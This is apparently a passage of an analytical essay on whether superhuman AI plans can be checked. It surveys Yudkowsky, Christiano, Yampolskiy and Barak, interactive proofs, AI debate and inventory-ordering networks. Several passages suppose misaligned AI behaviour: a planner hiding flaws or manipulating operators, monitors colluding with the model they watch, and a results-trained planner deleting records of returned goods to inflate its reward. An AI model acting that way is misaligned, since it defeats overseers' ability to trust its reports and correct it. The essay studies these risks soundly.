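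He reasons that any such act that people can't already perform must rely on something the AI has worked out and they haven't. At the least, the AI knows that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result. People without that knowledge can't trace everything the sequence will do. If they could, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain, since people couldn't be sure of foreseeing every effect even if the plan came from someone of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them.

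The planner knowing something we don't is not enough to establish his claim. A chemist who brings a new drug to a regulator also knows something the regulator doesn't, but the regulator can learn it from her data or run a trial. The claim therefore depends mainly on the other circumstances: the planner may be lying, the plan affects a world nobody fully understands, and a trial run might itself be the catastrophe.

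Yudkowsky also expects an AI to think in alien concepts that don't translate well into human ones. He thinks a superintelligence could exploit its operators' minds, which are prone to hypnosis, psychosis and optical illusions for reasons that people poorly understand. The operators might see its strategy for manipulating them and still not understand why it worked.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that AI systems would eventually be wildly superhuman, and that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running somewhere. But he thought the claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in virtually every domain of practical research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

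He also disliked the idea of a pivotal act. AI systems could reduce the danger by contributing to alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly, and no single contribution would have to save the world. People would then check many modest outputs instead of one huge plan.

Christiano was also not convinced that AI systems would have alien thoughts, because they may learn much of how to think by predicting what humans do, and may build up scientific knowledge through inquiry that human scientists would recognise. They might know roughly what people know, or even less, and do better because they think much faster. He expected early systems to take on big technological projects by combining skills learned on small tasks, in collaborations that would at first include many people. Somebody would presumably understand each piece of a plan made this way.

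Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, but there are plenty of examples of work that is easier to check than to do. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she could never have had herself, and testing a computer chip is far easier than building one.

Checking work is not always easier than producing it. Much of an expert's skill lies in knowing what to look for, and someone who doesn't know that can't judge the expert's work. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A spy or a fraudster chooses the flaws that a checker is most likely to miss. Even then, the checker may have an advantage if someone else helps, because following an argument that a chip is a fake is probably easier than designing a fake that fools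 everybody.

Checking a plan can also be much easier than devising it and still be too hard for people. If checking takes a hundredth of the work, a plan that took the equivalent of a thousand years of human work to devise would take ten years of human work to check.

How hard it is to check the pump company's production schedule depends on what the managers want to confirm. A clerk can verify that it never puts two jobs on one machine at once. Proving that no cheaper schedule exists may take an enormous calculation. Making sure the schedule will harm nobody in the next ten years is harder still, because nobody can list all the possible harms. Christiano's rule seems to hold for the clerk's check, but Yudkowsky is mostly worried about the harms.

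The disagreement has lasted. A later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, attributes most of the difference between its author's expectations and Christiano's to this one question of how easy it is to verify solutions.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the wider case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they admit that the future of AI is hard to imagine but think it is easy to predict that building superhuman AI would, by default, lead to losing control of it. They are confident about the outcome but not the steps leading to it, which is Vingean uncertainty on a large scale. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to their chapter "We'd Lose", explains in more detail why trying to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligence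 would be so risky.

The critical response *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also takes the book's core argument to start from people's inability to predict what advanced AI systems will do. The post calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence, which it puts at more than 98 per cent. A review in Lawfare notes that his pessimism has remained stable since 2022 although much has changed in AI. Unpredictability alone isn't enough to forecast disaster. Spectators could predict that Deep Blue would win because they knew its goal was to win. If nobody knows a planner's goal, they can't predict the outcome from its skill alone, unless nearly every goal would lead it to take control.

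### Whether some decisions have no usable explanation

None of this establishes that a plan could be opaque. People might fail to predict a plan, recognise it or check it in time, and still follow an honest account of why it works. Yampolskiy argues that even this would sometimes be impossible. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he makes two related claims about certain decisions of advanced AI systems:

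- Unexplainability: the system can't give an explanation that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible.
- Incomprehensibility: no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100 per cent accurate.

He illustrates the first with a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation could list all hundred along with the network's internal settings, but that would be little more than a copy of the network, and no use to the applicant. An explanation that gave only the one or two most important facts would be easy to understand but inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

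To show that the problem is unavoidable, Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information. A computer can represent a decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a string of ones and zeros. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant. But there aren't enough short strings to go round:

strings of exactly N digits: 2ᴺ

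strings of fewer than N digits: 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1

There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits and only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one ten-digit string has no shorter description of its own. Most strings hardly compress at all, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more.

The arithmetic is right, but it covers all possible strings, most of which are as patternless as a series of coin tosses. It doesn't show that any good plan is patternless. The pump company's orders for a year might fill a binder, but the rule "top up to 500", together with the sales and delivery records, would reproduce every figure in it.

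Compressing a plan also differs from understanding it. Suppose the planner inspects its suppliers on 50 randomly chosen dates so that they can't prepare. Listing the dates is probably the shortest way to reproduce them, but one sentence can explain the reason for them. Conversely, a short program can print a billion digits of pi, but nobody can explain why the last digit is what it is, except by saying that the calculation comes out that way. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado that the usual measure of compressibility captures how much information a string contains, but not how hard it is to understand.

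Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He rejects this option because the AI would make worse decisions. That follows only if the best decision has no short explanation, which is what he was trying to prove. In the inventory problem that Scarf solved, the best decision has a very short explanation.

His standard of accuracy is also strict. The bank could tell a refused applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been 3,000 dollars higher. This explanation leaves out nearly all of the hundred facts, but it can be exactly true, and it may be all she wants to know. People usually accept such explanations from each other. Yampolskiy replies that there is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it, and for safety he has a point. If the planner's summary covered 99 considerations but left out the risk of flooding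 the next village, the managers could understand the costs well enough and still not know about the danger.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If each decision corresponds to a mathematical statement and each explanation to a proof, some decisions have no explanation. He admits that this translation may not preserve what the decisions are about. Even if it does, a planner can't base its choice on a proof that doesn't exist. It must have chosen the plan on other grounds, such as a simulation or a method that had worked before, and it could at least tell the managers what those were.

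Yampolskiy's more ordinary arguments, about the limits of human minds, are harder to answer. If a chess program sacrifices its queen to force checkmate in twelve moves, a strong player could work through the complete proof, but other proofs may be too long for anyone to survey. People can keep about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might keep a trillion. In principle, a programmer could turn any neural network into a gigantic tree of "if" statements that people could read but not understand. Yampolskiy expects that explaining some of a superintelligence's decisions to the smartest human would be harder than explaining quantum physics to a four-year-old.

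### Whether people can learn anything in steps

A four-year-old, however, can grow up and take a physics degree. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He bases this partly on the fact that a computer able to perform a certain small set of operations can run any program, given enough time and memory. A faster or bigger computer can't compute anything that such a machine never could. Deutsch thinks the human mind is universal in a similar way. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but in his view people could still come to understand any explanation it found, using machines to add to their own speed and memory.

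Yampolskiy partly agrees, accepting that people with infinite time may belong to the same theoretical class as a superintelligence, but he objects that in practice their time is limited. Suppose an explanation has ten million steps, each as easy as a line of school algebra, and a reader needs a minute for each. Working eight hours a day for 250 days a year, she would finish in about 83 years. A thousand readers could split the steps and finish in a month, but none would know enough of the explanation to say why the plan works.

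People normally deal with long explanations by bundling steps together. A mathematician who has followed the proof of a theorem can then use the theorem as a single step. If the planner's ten million steps fall into a few hundred bundles, each with its own purpose, the reader might learn them in a year or two. But Deutsch's argument doesn't guarantee that such bundles exist, and without them, better notes and faster software won't give her much more than a record of the calculation.

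People might lack the concepts to follow a plan, even with enough time. They have acquired new concepts before, such as zero, energy and the gene, and Deutsch sees no reason why they should ever have to stop. A sceptic can ask why the human brain should be past the last threshold of understanding when a chimpanzee's is not. Examples can't settle this, because nobody can describe an idea that no human can grasp.

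One suggestion in an online discussion of superintelligence was that, for some tasks, even a superhuman planner would have to produce plans humans can understand, because people have to use the results. A city that its residents couldn't make sense of would be a bad city. The same applies to a factory with human workers, though less and less as machines replace them.

Another participant objected that in chess endgames with few pieces, computers have already found solutions nobody understands. By examining every possible continuation, a computer can prove that a baffling series of moves is best. The complete list of alternatives may be the only reason for those moves, in which case no mind, however intelligent, could understand them more deeply.

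The reply was that a superintelligence can't examine everything either. There are far too many possible viruses or microscopic machines for any computer to check. If baffling plans can only come from exhaustive search, a planner will rarely find one outside small, closed problems. It would do better with a good sense of where to look, like an expert player who considers only a few promising moves. That sense would be an internal guide much more compact than the full list of possibilities, and perhaps people could learn it. Nobody in the discussion could say whether they could, and this also seems to be the main point on which Deutsch and Yampolskiy disagree.

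### When the explanation comes too late

The same discussion considered whether someone could explain a nuclear bomb to a person from the sixteenth century, who knows about guns but not about Newton's physics. The optimists thought textbooks could teach him the ideas one at a time, provided the teacher wanted him to understand, though a day's tour of a nuclear plant wouldn't be enough. They thought people today could probably use the same method to learn how a cure for ageing worked. One sceptic replied that the average person in the sixteenth century couldn't read and could barely add or subtract. Another thought the optimists were assuming their conclusion, since a superintelligence's cure might look like a random series of interventions with no explanation that people could use.

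Even if the optimists are right that people could learn to understand such plans, they may not learn in time. Sixteenth-century Britain could not have saved itself in a war with the twenty-first-century United States by learning about nuclear weapons, because that would have taken years and the war might have been over in an afternoon. One participant objected that this comparison gives the AI a 500-year lead before anyone notices that it is out of control, which assumes an extraordinarily powerful system from the start. A smaller lead might still be enough if the AI could carry out its plan before people could learn to understand it.

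The pump company and its planner are not adversaries, so its managers could refuse to sign any plan until they understood the reasons for it. But the company would lose money while they studied it, a loss that a competitor could avoid by signing without reading.

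## Whether elaborate plans pay, and whether they can be checked

A competitor that approves plans without reading them gains an advantage only if plans people can't understand work better than plans they can. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that in long-term strategy, such plans mostly wouldn't work better. They were responding to people who expect an AI to take control of the world by out-planning humanity. The "3-dimensional chess" in their title refers to strategies too deep for people to understand.

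They conceded at the start that someone would build an AI far better than people in many fields, and that an AI could plan years ahead. But they argued that its opponents would have AI tools for shorter jobs such as engineering and programming. So they imagined two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI.

### An adviser and a chief executive

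An AI adviser suggests decisions and explains how each would improve something the managers can measure. It might suggest that the pump company sell its smallest pump at a loss to gain market share. The managers decide whether to do it, and if they do, they can check the market share each month.

Suppose an AI chief executive chooses a company's whole strategy. The individual steps need not bring any measurable progress, and there is no short explanation of why the strategy is good. The company benefits only if it carries the strategy through, so the managers have to follow it on trust. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess computer that gives up its queen because it can counter every reply, however the game continues. The only explanation may be an enormous tree of possible games, and a strategy like that would be opaque to people.

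The loss-making pump shows that the line between the two isn't sharp. The advice is bad if judged by this year's profit, and the managers can accept it only because they already believe that market share leads to profit later. Chess players similarly use the number of pieces on the board to judge progress, and a queen sacrifice baffles them because it scores badly on that measure. A long strategy is easier to follow if people have a good way to measure progress halfway through.

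Barak and Edelman also considered a chief executive with superhuman "gut feeling". They couldn't rule this out, but saw no sign of such intuition in what neural networks had achieved. They added that great executives' intuition is often more about which measure to put first, such as customers' experience over short-term profit, than about particular decisions.

### How far ahead calculation helps

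One argument against elaborate plans is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future. Companies and countries contain many people who are hard to predict, and small errors in a forecast grow until a sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule.

Suppose the planner's error in forecasting the demand for pumps doubles every week. Measuring today's market a thousand times more accurately would let it forecast only about ten weeks further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add another ten weeks. Past the limit of its range, its forecast would be no better than the average sales for the season, which people can already look up.

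Long plans can fail in a similar way. If each of n steps has to go as foreseen, and each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then

probability that the whole plan works = 0.9ⁿ

If each step of a plan independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, a five-step plan works about 59 per cent of the time, a ten-step plan 35 per cent and a 20-step plan 12 per cent. A shorter plan would therefore usually do better, however brilliant the last step of the longer one was.

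But the same formula can work in a better planner's favour. If a superintelligence raised the probability at each step from 0.9 to 0.99, its 20-step plan would work about 82 per cent of the time. Its lead over the ordinary planner would grow from nine percentage points on a one-step plan to about 70 on a 20-step plan. Long plans therefore magnify differences in skill when skill can prevent the failures. Barak and Edelman's argument holds only if most failures come from chance that intelligence cannot remove. That seems plausible for a lorry breaking down, but less so for a supplier's reaction to an offer.

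### Plans that change as they go

The 12 per cent figure also assumes that nobody reacts when something goes wrong. Suppose instead that the company can repeat a failed step until it succeeds, and that each attempt takes a week. Then, even if the planner is no better at foreseeing the future, the company will finish all 20 steps in about 22 weeks on average, and within 25 weeks about 97 per cent of the time.

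This works only if the company notices each failure and can try again. If one failure in ten ends the project, as a fire that destroys the factory would, the chance of ever finishing falls to about 80 per cent. A planner trying to deceive somebody may not get a second try.

A plan that adapts may be easier or harder to understand than a fixed one. If every step can turn out in two ways, 20 steps can produce 1,048,576 sequences of outcomes, too many for a readable document to list separately. But the rule "repeat the step until it works" covers all of them, just as a clerk can follow "top up to 500" after any week's sales. The chess computer's queen sacrifice is also part of an adaptive plan, since the next move depends on the opponent's reply, but there may be no short rule for choosing that move.

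A planner can also avoid writing the tree down by making a new plan every Monday. The managers would then find it harder to know what the company will be doing in a year, because they would have to predict both events and the planner's responses. Each week's decision might be easier to judge, since they would already have seen the results of the last one. But 50 sensible decisions can lead to a company that nobody would have agreed to create. For example, if the planner rents one extra warehouse each month, with a good reason every time, no single lease will look alarming.

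### Weather forecasts and Swedish conscripts

Barak and Edelman use weather forecasting as evidence. Technology has made forecasts much more accurate, but accuracy still falls sharply for dates further ahead. Models that need heavy computation are most useful for forecasts days to weeks ahead. Barak and Edelman also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not so hard that even elaborate statistics can't beat a random guess.

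But a weather forecaster can't do much to change the weather, while the pump company's planner could make demand less uncertain by paying customers to order early. So the weather is good evidence about the limits of prediction but weaker evidence about the limits of strategy.

Their other evidence is about people. Sweden's army gave recruits a cognitive test, and economists later compared the scores of men in different occupations. Barak and Edelman contrast jobs they think require long-range decisions, such as mayor and chief executive, with jobs such as doctor and economist.

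| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

The heads of the largest companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent for that ability, about three standard deviations above the average.

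But these scores could not have shown that, because the army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even the top score is only two standard deviations above the average. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the company, as one would expect if running something more complicated took more ability.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Barak and Edelman's essay called this its weakest point. He wrote that competent chief executives are quite clever even if they aren't at the very top, that they also rely on long experience and on abilities the test doesn't measure well, and that companies don't always pick the best candidate. He thought executives' high pay and above-average scores were, if anything, evidence that their ability matters. The comparison also covers a narrow range. The doctors and the heads of large companies differ by about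 a third of a standard deviation, and a superintelligent planner would differ from both by far more than any two occupations differ from each other.

One of the blog's readers objected that an AI would need only one strategy that humans couldn't comprehend to gain a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Their heuristic arguments can't do that, and they didn't claim to have proved anything. But such a strategy would help the AI only if the AI could tell it from the others, which will be hard if the future is as unpredictable as Barak and Edelman think.

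Another reader pointed out that scientists also work on long-term projects. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it wasn't obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If an AI can do all of science, it may not be confined to short-term work.

### What machines have learned to do since 2022

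In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had so far achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They thought it would struggle with long tasks because a system rewarded only at the end may hardly ever receive a reward. If each step has a one in ten chance of leading to a dead end, about one attempt in eight gets through 20 steps, and about one in 38,000 gets through 100.

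That premise is out of date. AI companies have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to work through long problems in mathematics and programming. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), a post on Barak's blog, gives this "time horizon" as 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. The AXRP interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and later models have gone further. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a METR researcher wrote that her January forecasts for the whole year already seemed much too conservative about a month later.

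Reliability is lower on long tasks, as the formula suggests. Toby Ord, a philosopher, has proposed that an AI system has something like a half-life, with the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If GPT-5 had an exact half-life of 137 minutes, it should have managed an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of up to about 44 minutes. Its actual horizon at that rate was only 26 minutes, but its success rate also falls more slowly on long tasks than a fixed half-life implies, perhaps because it recovers from some of its mistakes or because some long tasks are easy for their length. A reader of Ho's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025) expected the half-life to be shorter for broader tasks that better reflect economic value.

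Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's benchmark isn't designed well enough to justify how heavily people rely on it. Even if the numbers are right, they don't measure foresight, because a programming task that takes a person five hours usually has a right answer that doesn't depend on what customers or rivals do next year. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggests that for month-long tasks, the most important question is whether there is a "test oracle", a reliable way to tell whether the result is correct. A company's ten-year strategy has no such oracle. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, finds that AI still struggles to run a business.

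The advances have therefore refuted one premise of the 2022 essay but have not weakened its conclusion much. They came mainly on problems where a computer can check the answer, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to be good at those.

Barak had changed his emphasis by 2025, when he accepted METR's trend but allowed for a "messiness tax" when models move from tidy tests to real work. He noted that people need breaks and have to share work, so they divide long projects into pieces that take a day, a month or a quarter. He thought an AI that could reliably handle pieces of a certain length might simulate any group of people working for as long as necessary. A very long plan made this way could consist of parts that people understand.

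Barak was working at OpenAI as well as Harvard when he wrote *It's 2030 and we fucked up* (Windows on Theory, 2026), which describes an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, and Barak writes that the model can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". He also writes that a player with a large advantage in intelligence could predict its opponent's strategy and have strategies the opponent doesn't know about. This sounds closer to Yudkowsky than the 2022 essay did, but Barak's answer is to ensure that defenders have more computing power than attackers. He still doubts long-range foresight, and in a 2026 comment he advises safety researchers to look for measurable effects within a few years, because the future beyond that is "extremely uncertain".

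### How a weak checker can catch a strong liar

Barak and Edelman, like Christiano, thought that checking is easier than solving, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple checker. They drew on theoretical computer science, where this idea recurs. For example, a person might need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but can check in seconds that 83 × 97 is right.

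An *interactive proof* extends this to claims that nobody can check by reading an answer. The checker asks questions, chosen partly at random, and a liar eventually gets one wrong. Suppose a colour-blind storeman has two motors that look identical to him, and a colleague claims that one is red and the other green. The storeman hides them behind a screen, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the colours differ, she can always tell. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So if she gets all 20 right, the storeman can be almost certain that the colours differ, though he still can't see the difference.

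In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that this method lets a checker verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory. The checker needs only a modest amount of computing time, even if solving the problem would take longer than the age of the universe. "Modest" here means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. These problems include working out who wins many board games, provided the rules limit the number of moves.

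The method turns the tree of possible games into a claim about polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than ten points. If the prover sends a false polynomial and the checker tests it at a point chosen at random from a million, the chance that it matches the true one there is at most 1 in 100,000. Otherwise, the prover has to support its false claim with another about a slightly simpler expression, and so on until the expression is simple enough for the checker to work out alone.

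Barak and Edelman worried that the only explanation for the queen sacrifice might be an enormous tree of moves. But in a game of limited length, a checker could become almost certain that the sacrifice wins without going through the tree or understanding why it wins. Barak and Edelman's other example, that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics although its discovery took thousands of years, is about understanding. A planner might convince the managers and still be unable to teach them anything.

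The theorem also assumes the prover has as much computing power as it needs. A real planner that chose the sacrifice because it resembled other good moves might be right but unable to produce the proof.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using *debate* to apply a similar idea to questions people care about. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who won.

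One system claims that the queen sacrifice wins, and the other picks the reply it thinks is strongest. They take turns until the judge can see who is winning. With 30 choices at each of 20 moves, the full tree has more than 10²⁹ branches, but the judge has to look at only one. The first system always has an answer if its claim is true, but if the claim is false, the second can steer the debate towards the mistake. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing time can settle the same broad class of problems that Shamir's theorem covers.

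For the pump company, one system might claim that leasing the shed will cut costs, and the other might reply that the access road floods in spring. The managers would then only need to check the flood records.

Real debaters aren't perfect, and the managers may find a false argument more persuasive than a true one. A system might also build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. Its opponent would suspect the conclusion but couldn't point to a faulty step. The method also depends on the two systems opposing each other, which they might not do if they shared a purpose of their own.

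### Why a business plan isn't a theorem

The claim "This plan will make the pump company more profitable over ten years and harm nobody" lacks the exact meaning of "White can force a win from this position," because a business doesn't have complete rules as chess does, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Even if two debaters narrowed their disagreement to a single question, such as whether a rival will cut its prices next spring, the judge might be unable to answer it.

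The company could write a simulation of its business and ask for a proof that costs fall in the simulation. Even if the proof were flawless, the managers would still have to trust that the simulation resembles the world. Mathematicians have a milder form of this problem with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own language. The University of Oxford's *Mathematics and AI* (2026) explains that a person then only needs to check that the translation into Lean is right. For a factory, translating the business into a simulation would be most of the work.

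Weak checks also limit what people can delegate. METR (2026) warns that a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can't simply take over all shorter tasks. When reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, some tasks may be worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

Barak's more recent proposals rely less on proof. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), he points out that people already control companies and software they don't fully understand by making them meet specifications, regulations and contracts. He wants AI systems to make legible decisions and follow detailed rules rather than do "4D chess ethical calculations". A reader replied, much as Yampolskiy does, that a superintelligence might be unable to explain some actions that would be good for people.

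Somebody still has to check that the system follows the rules. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Barak thinks AI has arguably passed the point where human supervision is enough, and he relies on models to watch other models. If one monitor catches a bad plan 70 per cent of the time, three monitors that fail independently will catch it about 97 per cent of the time. If all three miss the same things, or cooperate with the planner, the extra two add nothing. Barak compares using models to monitor each other to asking a student to supervise his twin brother's exam. He thinks it works at present because each model does the task it is given, but says it would stop working if models had lasting goals of their own that stayed the same in every role.

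The company could ignore explanations and judge the planner by its results. The commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay expected businesses to do this more often as AI systems surpassed their reviewers, since running an engineer's program is often a better test than reading it. But a planner trained on results has a reason to tamper with the evidence. If its reward depends on recorded costs, it might delete the records of customers who returned their pumps. If managers discover this months later and train the planner not to do it, it may learn to be honest or to hide the returns for longer.

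That would undermine another of Barak and Edelman's claims, that systems trained on short tasks have little reason to develop long-term goals. A participant in the discussion replied that companies would take tampering seriously because, like false accounts, it would cost them money. Another expected companies to remove the visible symptoms but not the cause, and the rest of society to bear most of the eventual harm.

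## What learning systems do when they manage stock and run businesses

Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com have all used neural networks to decide how much stock to buy. Researchers can use such networks to test the two expectations about the pump company fairly directly, by training one without any built-in inventory theory and then examining its orders.

### How a network learns to place orders

Maggiar and colleagues gave their networks roughly the information a human buyer would have each week, including the last 32 weeks of demand for a product and the amount already in transit. They did not give the networks the demand distribution.

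The reward for a week is the profit:

reward = price × units sold − cost × units bought − penalty × sales missed − storage × units left over

Suppose one of the pump company's sites buys motors for 52 dollars and sells them for 60. Each missed sale also costs it a dollar in goodwill, and each leftover motor costs a dollar to store. Being one motor short therefore costs 9 dollars and having one left over costs 1 dollar, as in the earlier example, so the base-stock policy would top the stock up to 126 every week. If the site starts the week with 30 motors, it orders 96. If customers want 110, it takes in 6,600 dollars, pays 4,992 for the new motors and 16 to store the leftovers, and earns a reward of 1,592.

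To train the network, a computer replays a product's past demand with the network placing the orders. Simulated customers want the same number of motors whatever the company buys, so the computer can work out what any other orders would have earned. It calculates how a small change in each of the network's settings would have altered the total reward, then adjusts the settings to increase it. This is quicker than ordinary trial and error, where the computer has to estimate the effect of orders it never placed. Maggiar and colleagues trained on 40,000 simulated products and tested the results on 100,000 new ones.

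The test is limited because each network outputs only an order quantity. But a series of quantities can still be baffling, so it was possible for the networks to produce orders that nobody recognised.

### Rules the networks found for themselves

In the simplest problem, deliveries arrive immediately, and the best policy is provably to top up stock to a target level, which is called a base-stock policy. The researchers gave a trained network the same demand history with different amounts of stock on the shelf. Each extra unit of stock reduced the order by almost exactly one, as it would under a base-stock policy. Networks trained on only three products already ordered this way, although their targets were poor.

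The fully trained network earned 0.41 per cent less than a base-stock rule that used the true spread of demand, and exactly as much as one that estimated the spread from the same 32 weeks. These networks are tiny compared with a language model and are not superintelligent, but that hardly matters in this problem, because even a perfect planner would earn only 0.41 per cent more.

Maggiar and colleagues also tried harder problems, and the margins varied with the rule they used for comparison.

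| Problem | Rule for comparison | Network's earnings relative to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instant delivery | Best possible rule, using the true spread of demand | −0.4% |
| Delivery in 2 to 7 weeks | Base-stock rule designed for customers who wait | +0.8% to +5.7% |
| Goods that expire after 2 to 7 weeks | Base-stock rule with the best target for each product | −0.7% to −0.5% |
| Two suppliers, one a week faster | Best possible rule | −0.4% |
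| Two suppliers, one 2 to 7 weeks faster | Rule with one target for each supplier | −0.4% to +1.7% |

With two suppliers, the network also changed how it ordered as the cheaper supplier got slower. Its weekly order from that supplier became closer to a fixed amount, regardless of the stock on hand, and it used the faster supplier to respond to shortages. This is close to the constant order that surprised inventory theorists in 2004, and the network reached it without being given their results. However, the researchers plotted this for a single product with nothing in transit, a situation the network rarely encountered in training, so its orders there may be badly tuned.

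The researchers were also mostly looking for properties that theorists had already proved. When deliveries take seven weeks, the order depends on seven separate stock figures as well as the demand history, but a plot can show the effect of varying only two of these at a time. The network could be doing other useful things that nobody has thought to look for.

### What the networks gained by leaving the rules

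For goods that last two weeks, each extra unit on the shelf reduced the network's order by less than one unit, whereas topping up to a target would reduce it by exactly one. The reason is easy to understand. A week-old unit can serve this week's customers but not next week's, so it only partly replaces a fresh one. Theorists had already proved that the best policy has this property, though they have no simple formula for the policy itself.

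The network earned 23 per cent more than a base-stock rule that ignored the expiry date. But when the researchers searched for the best target for each product, the rule earned slightly more than the network. This comparison slightly favoured the rule, because the search used the test products themselves. Even so, the rule with a well-chosen target would have earned nearly as much as the network.

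The network's largest advantage over a serious rival was 5.7 per cent, when deliveries took seven weeks. Part of this may be due to a flaw in the rival rule, whose target was set as if customers would wait, although in the simulation they left. Against a rule with a separate limit on the stock due by each date, the advantage was 3.8 per cent. The researchers had no optimal policy to compare with for delays this long, so the results don't show how much more a better planner could gain, or how odd its orders would look.

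Maggiar and colleagues tested a network on real sales records from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain. They compared it with the textbook method of forecasting next week's demand and then stocking the amount that is best for that week alone. The network earned 0.62 per cent more over 85 weeks and 0.85 per cent more over 156 weeks. It held less stock, especially around Christmas. The textbook method ignores how long leftovers will sit on the shelf after the holiday, but any experienced shopkeeper knows that sales slow in January. Alvo and colleagues, who used the same chain's records, also beat several standard rules and found understandable reasons why those rules fell short.

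Some networks did produce orders that made no sense. After an earthquake in Ecuador in April 2016 caused a jump in demand, a few networks trained on small samples bought heavily and ended up with far more stock than appeared anywhere in their training data. At those stock levels their orders were essentially noise, and some kept buying despite a huge surplus. Among networks trained on 1,000 products, the median network earned about 2,198 per week for each product, but the average was a loss of about 735,000 because the worst failures were so expensive.

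A manager who followed these orders because he assumed they were strong ideas, as a spectator might assume about Deep Blue's odd moves, would have bankrupted the company. He would have needed to know whether the network had any experience of the situation it was in, and he couldn't have learned that from its good record in ordinary weeks.

The researchers prevented the runaway buying by adding a training penalty for breaking rules known from theory, such as ordering less when more is already in stock. The penalty also raised the median network's earnings by 0.69 per cent when the training set had 100 products, but it had no measurable effect on earnings when the set had 10,000. With that many examples, the network had already learned most of what the rules would have taught it.

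### Building the rule in

In *DeepStock*, the network sets a target and a fixed rule calculates the order from it. A second change makes the target itself a little easier to understand. The network chooses weights for five numbers (short-term and long-term past sales, short-term and long-term forecasts, and a constant), multiplies each number by its weight, and adds the results. If the short-term forecast for a motor is 300 and its weight is 1.2, the forecast contributes 360 to the target. A clerk who sees a target of 500 can therefore tell that most of it came from that forecast, but he can't see why the weight was 1.2, which the network calculated from about 190 facts about the product and the calendar.

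If DeepStock tops up to a target, this is weaker evidence that machines rediscover human rules, because its engineers built that rule in. It is still some evidence, because the network also receives the stock level and could use it to undo the rule. For example, a network that had learned to order 80 motors regardless of stock could always set its target 80 above the current level. To check for something like this, someone would have to vary the stock and watch the target, as Maggiar and colleagues did with orders.

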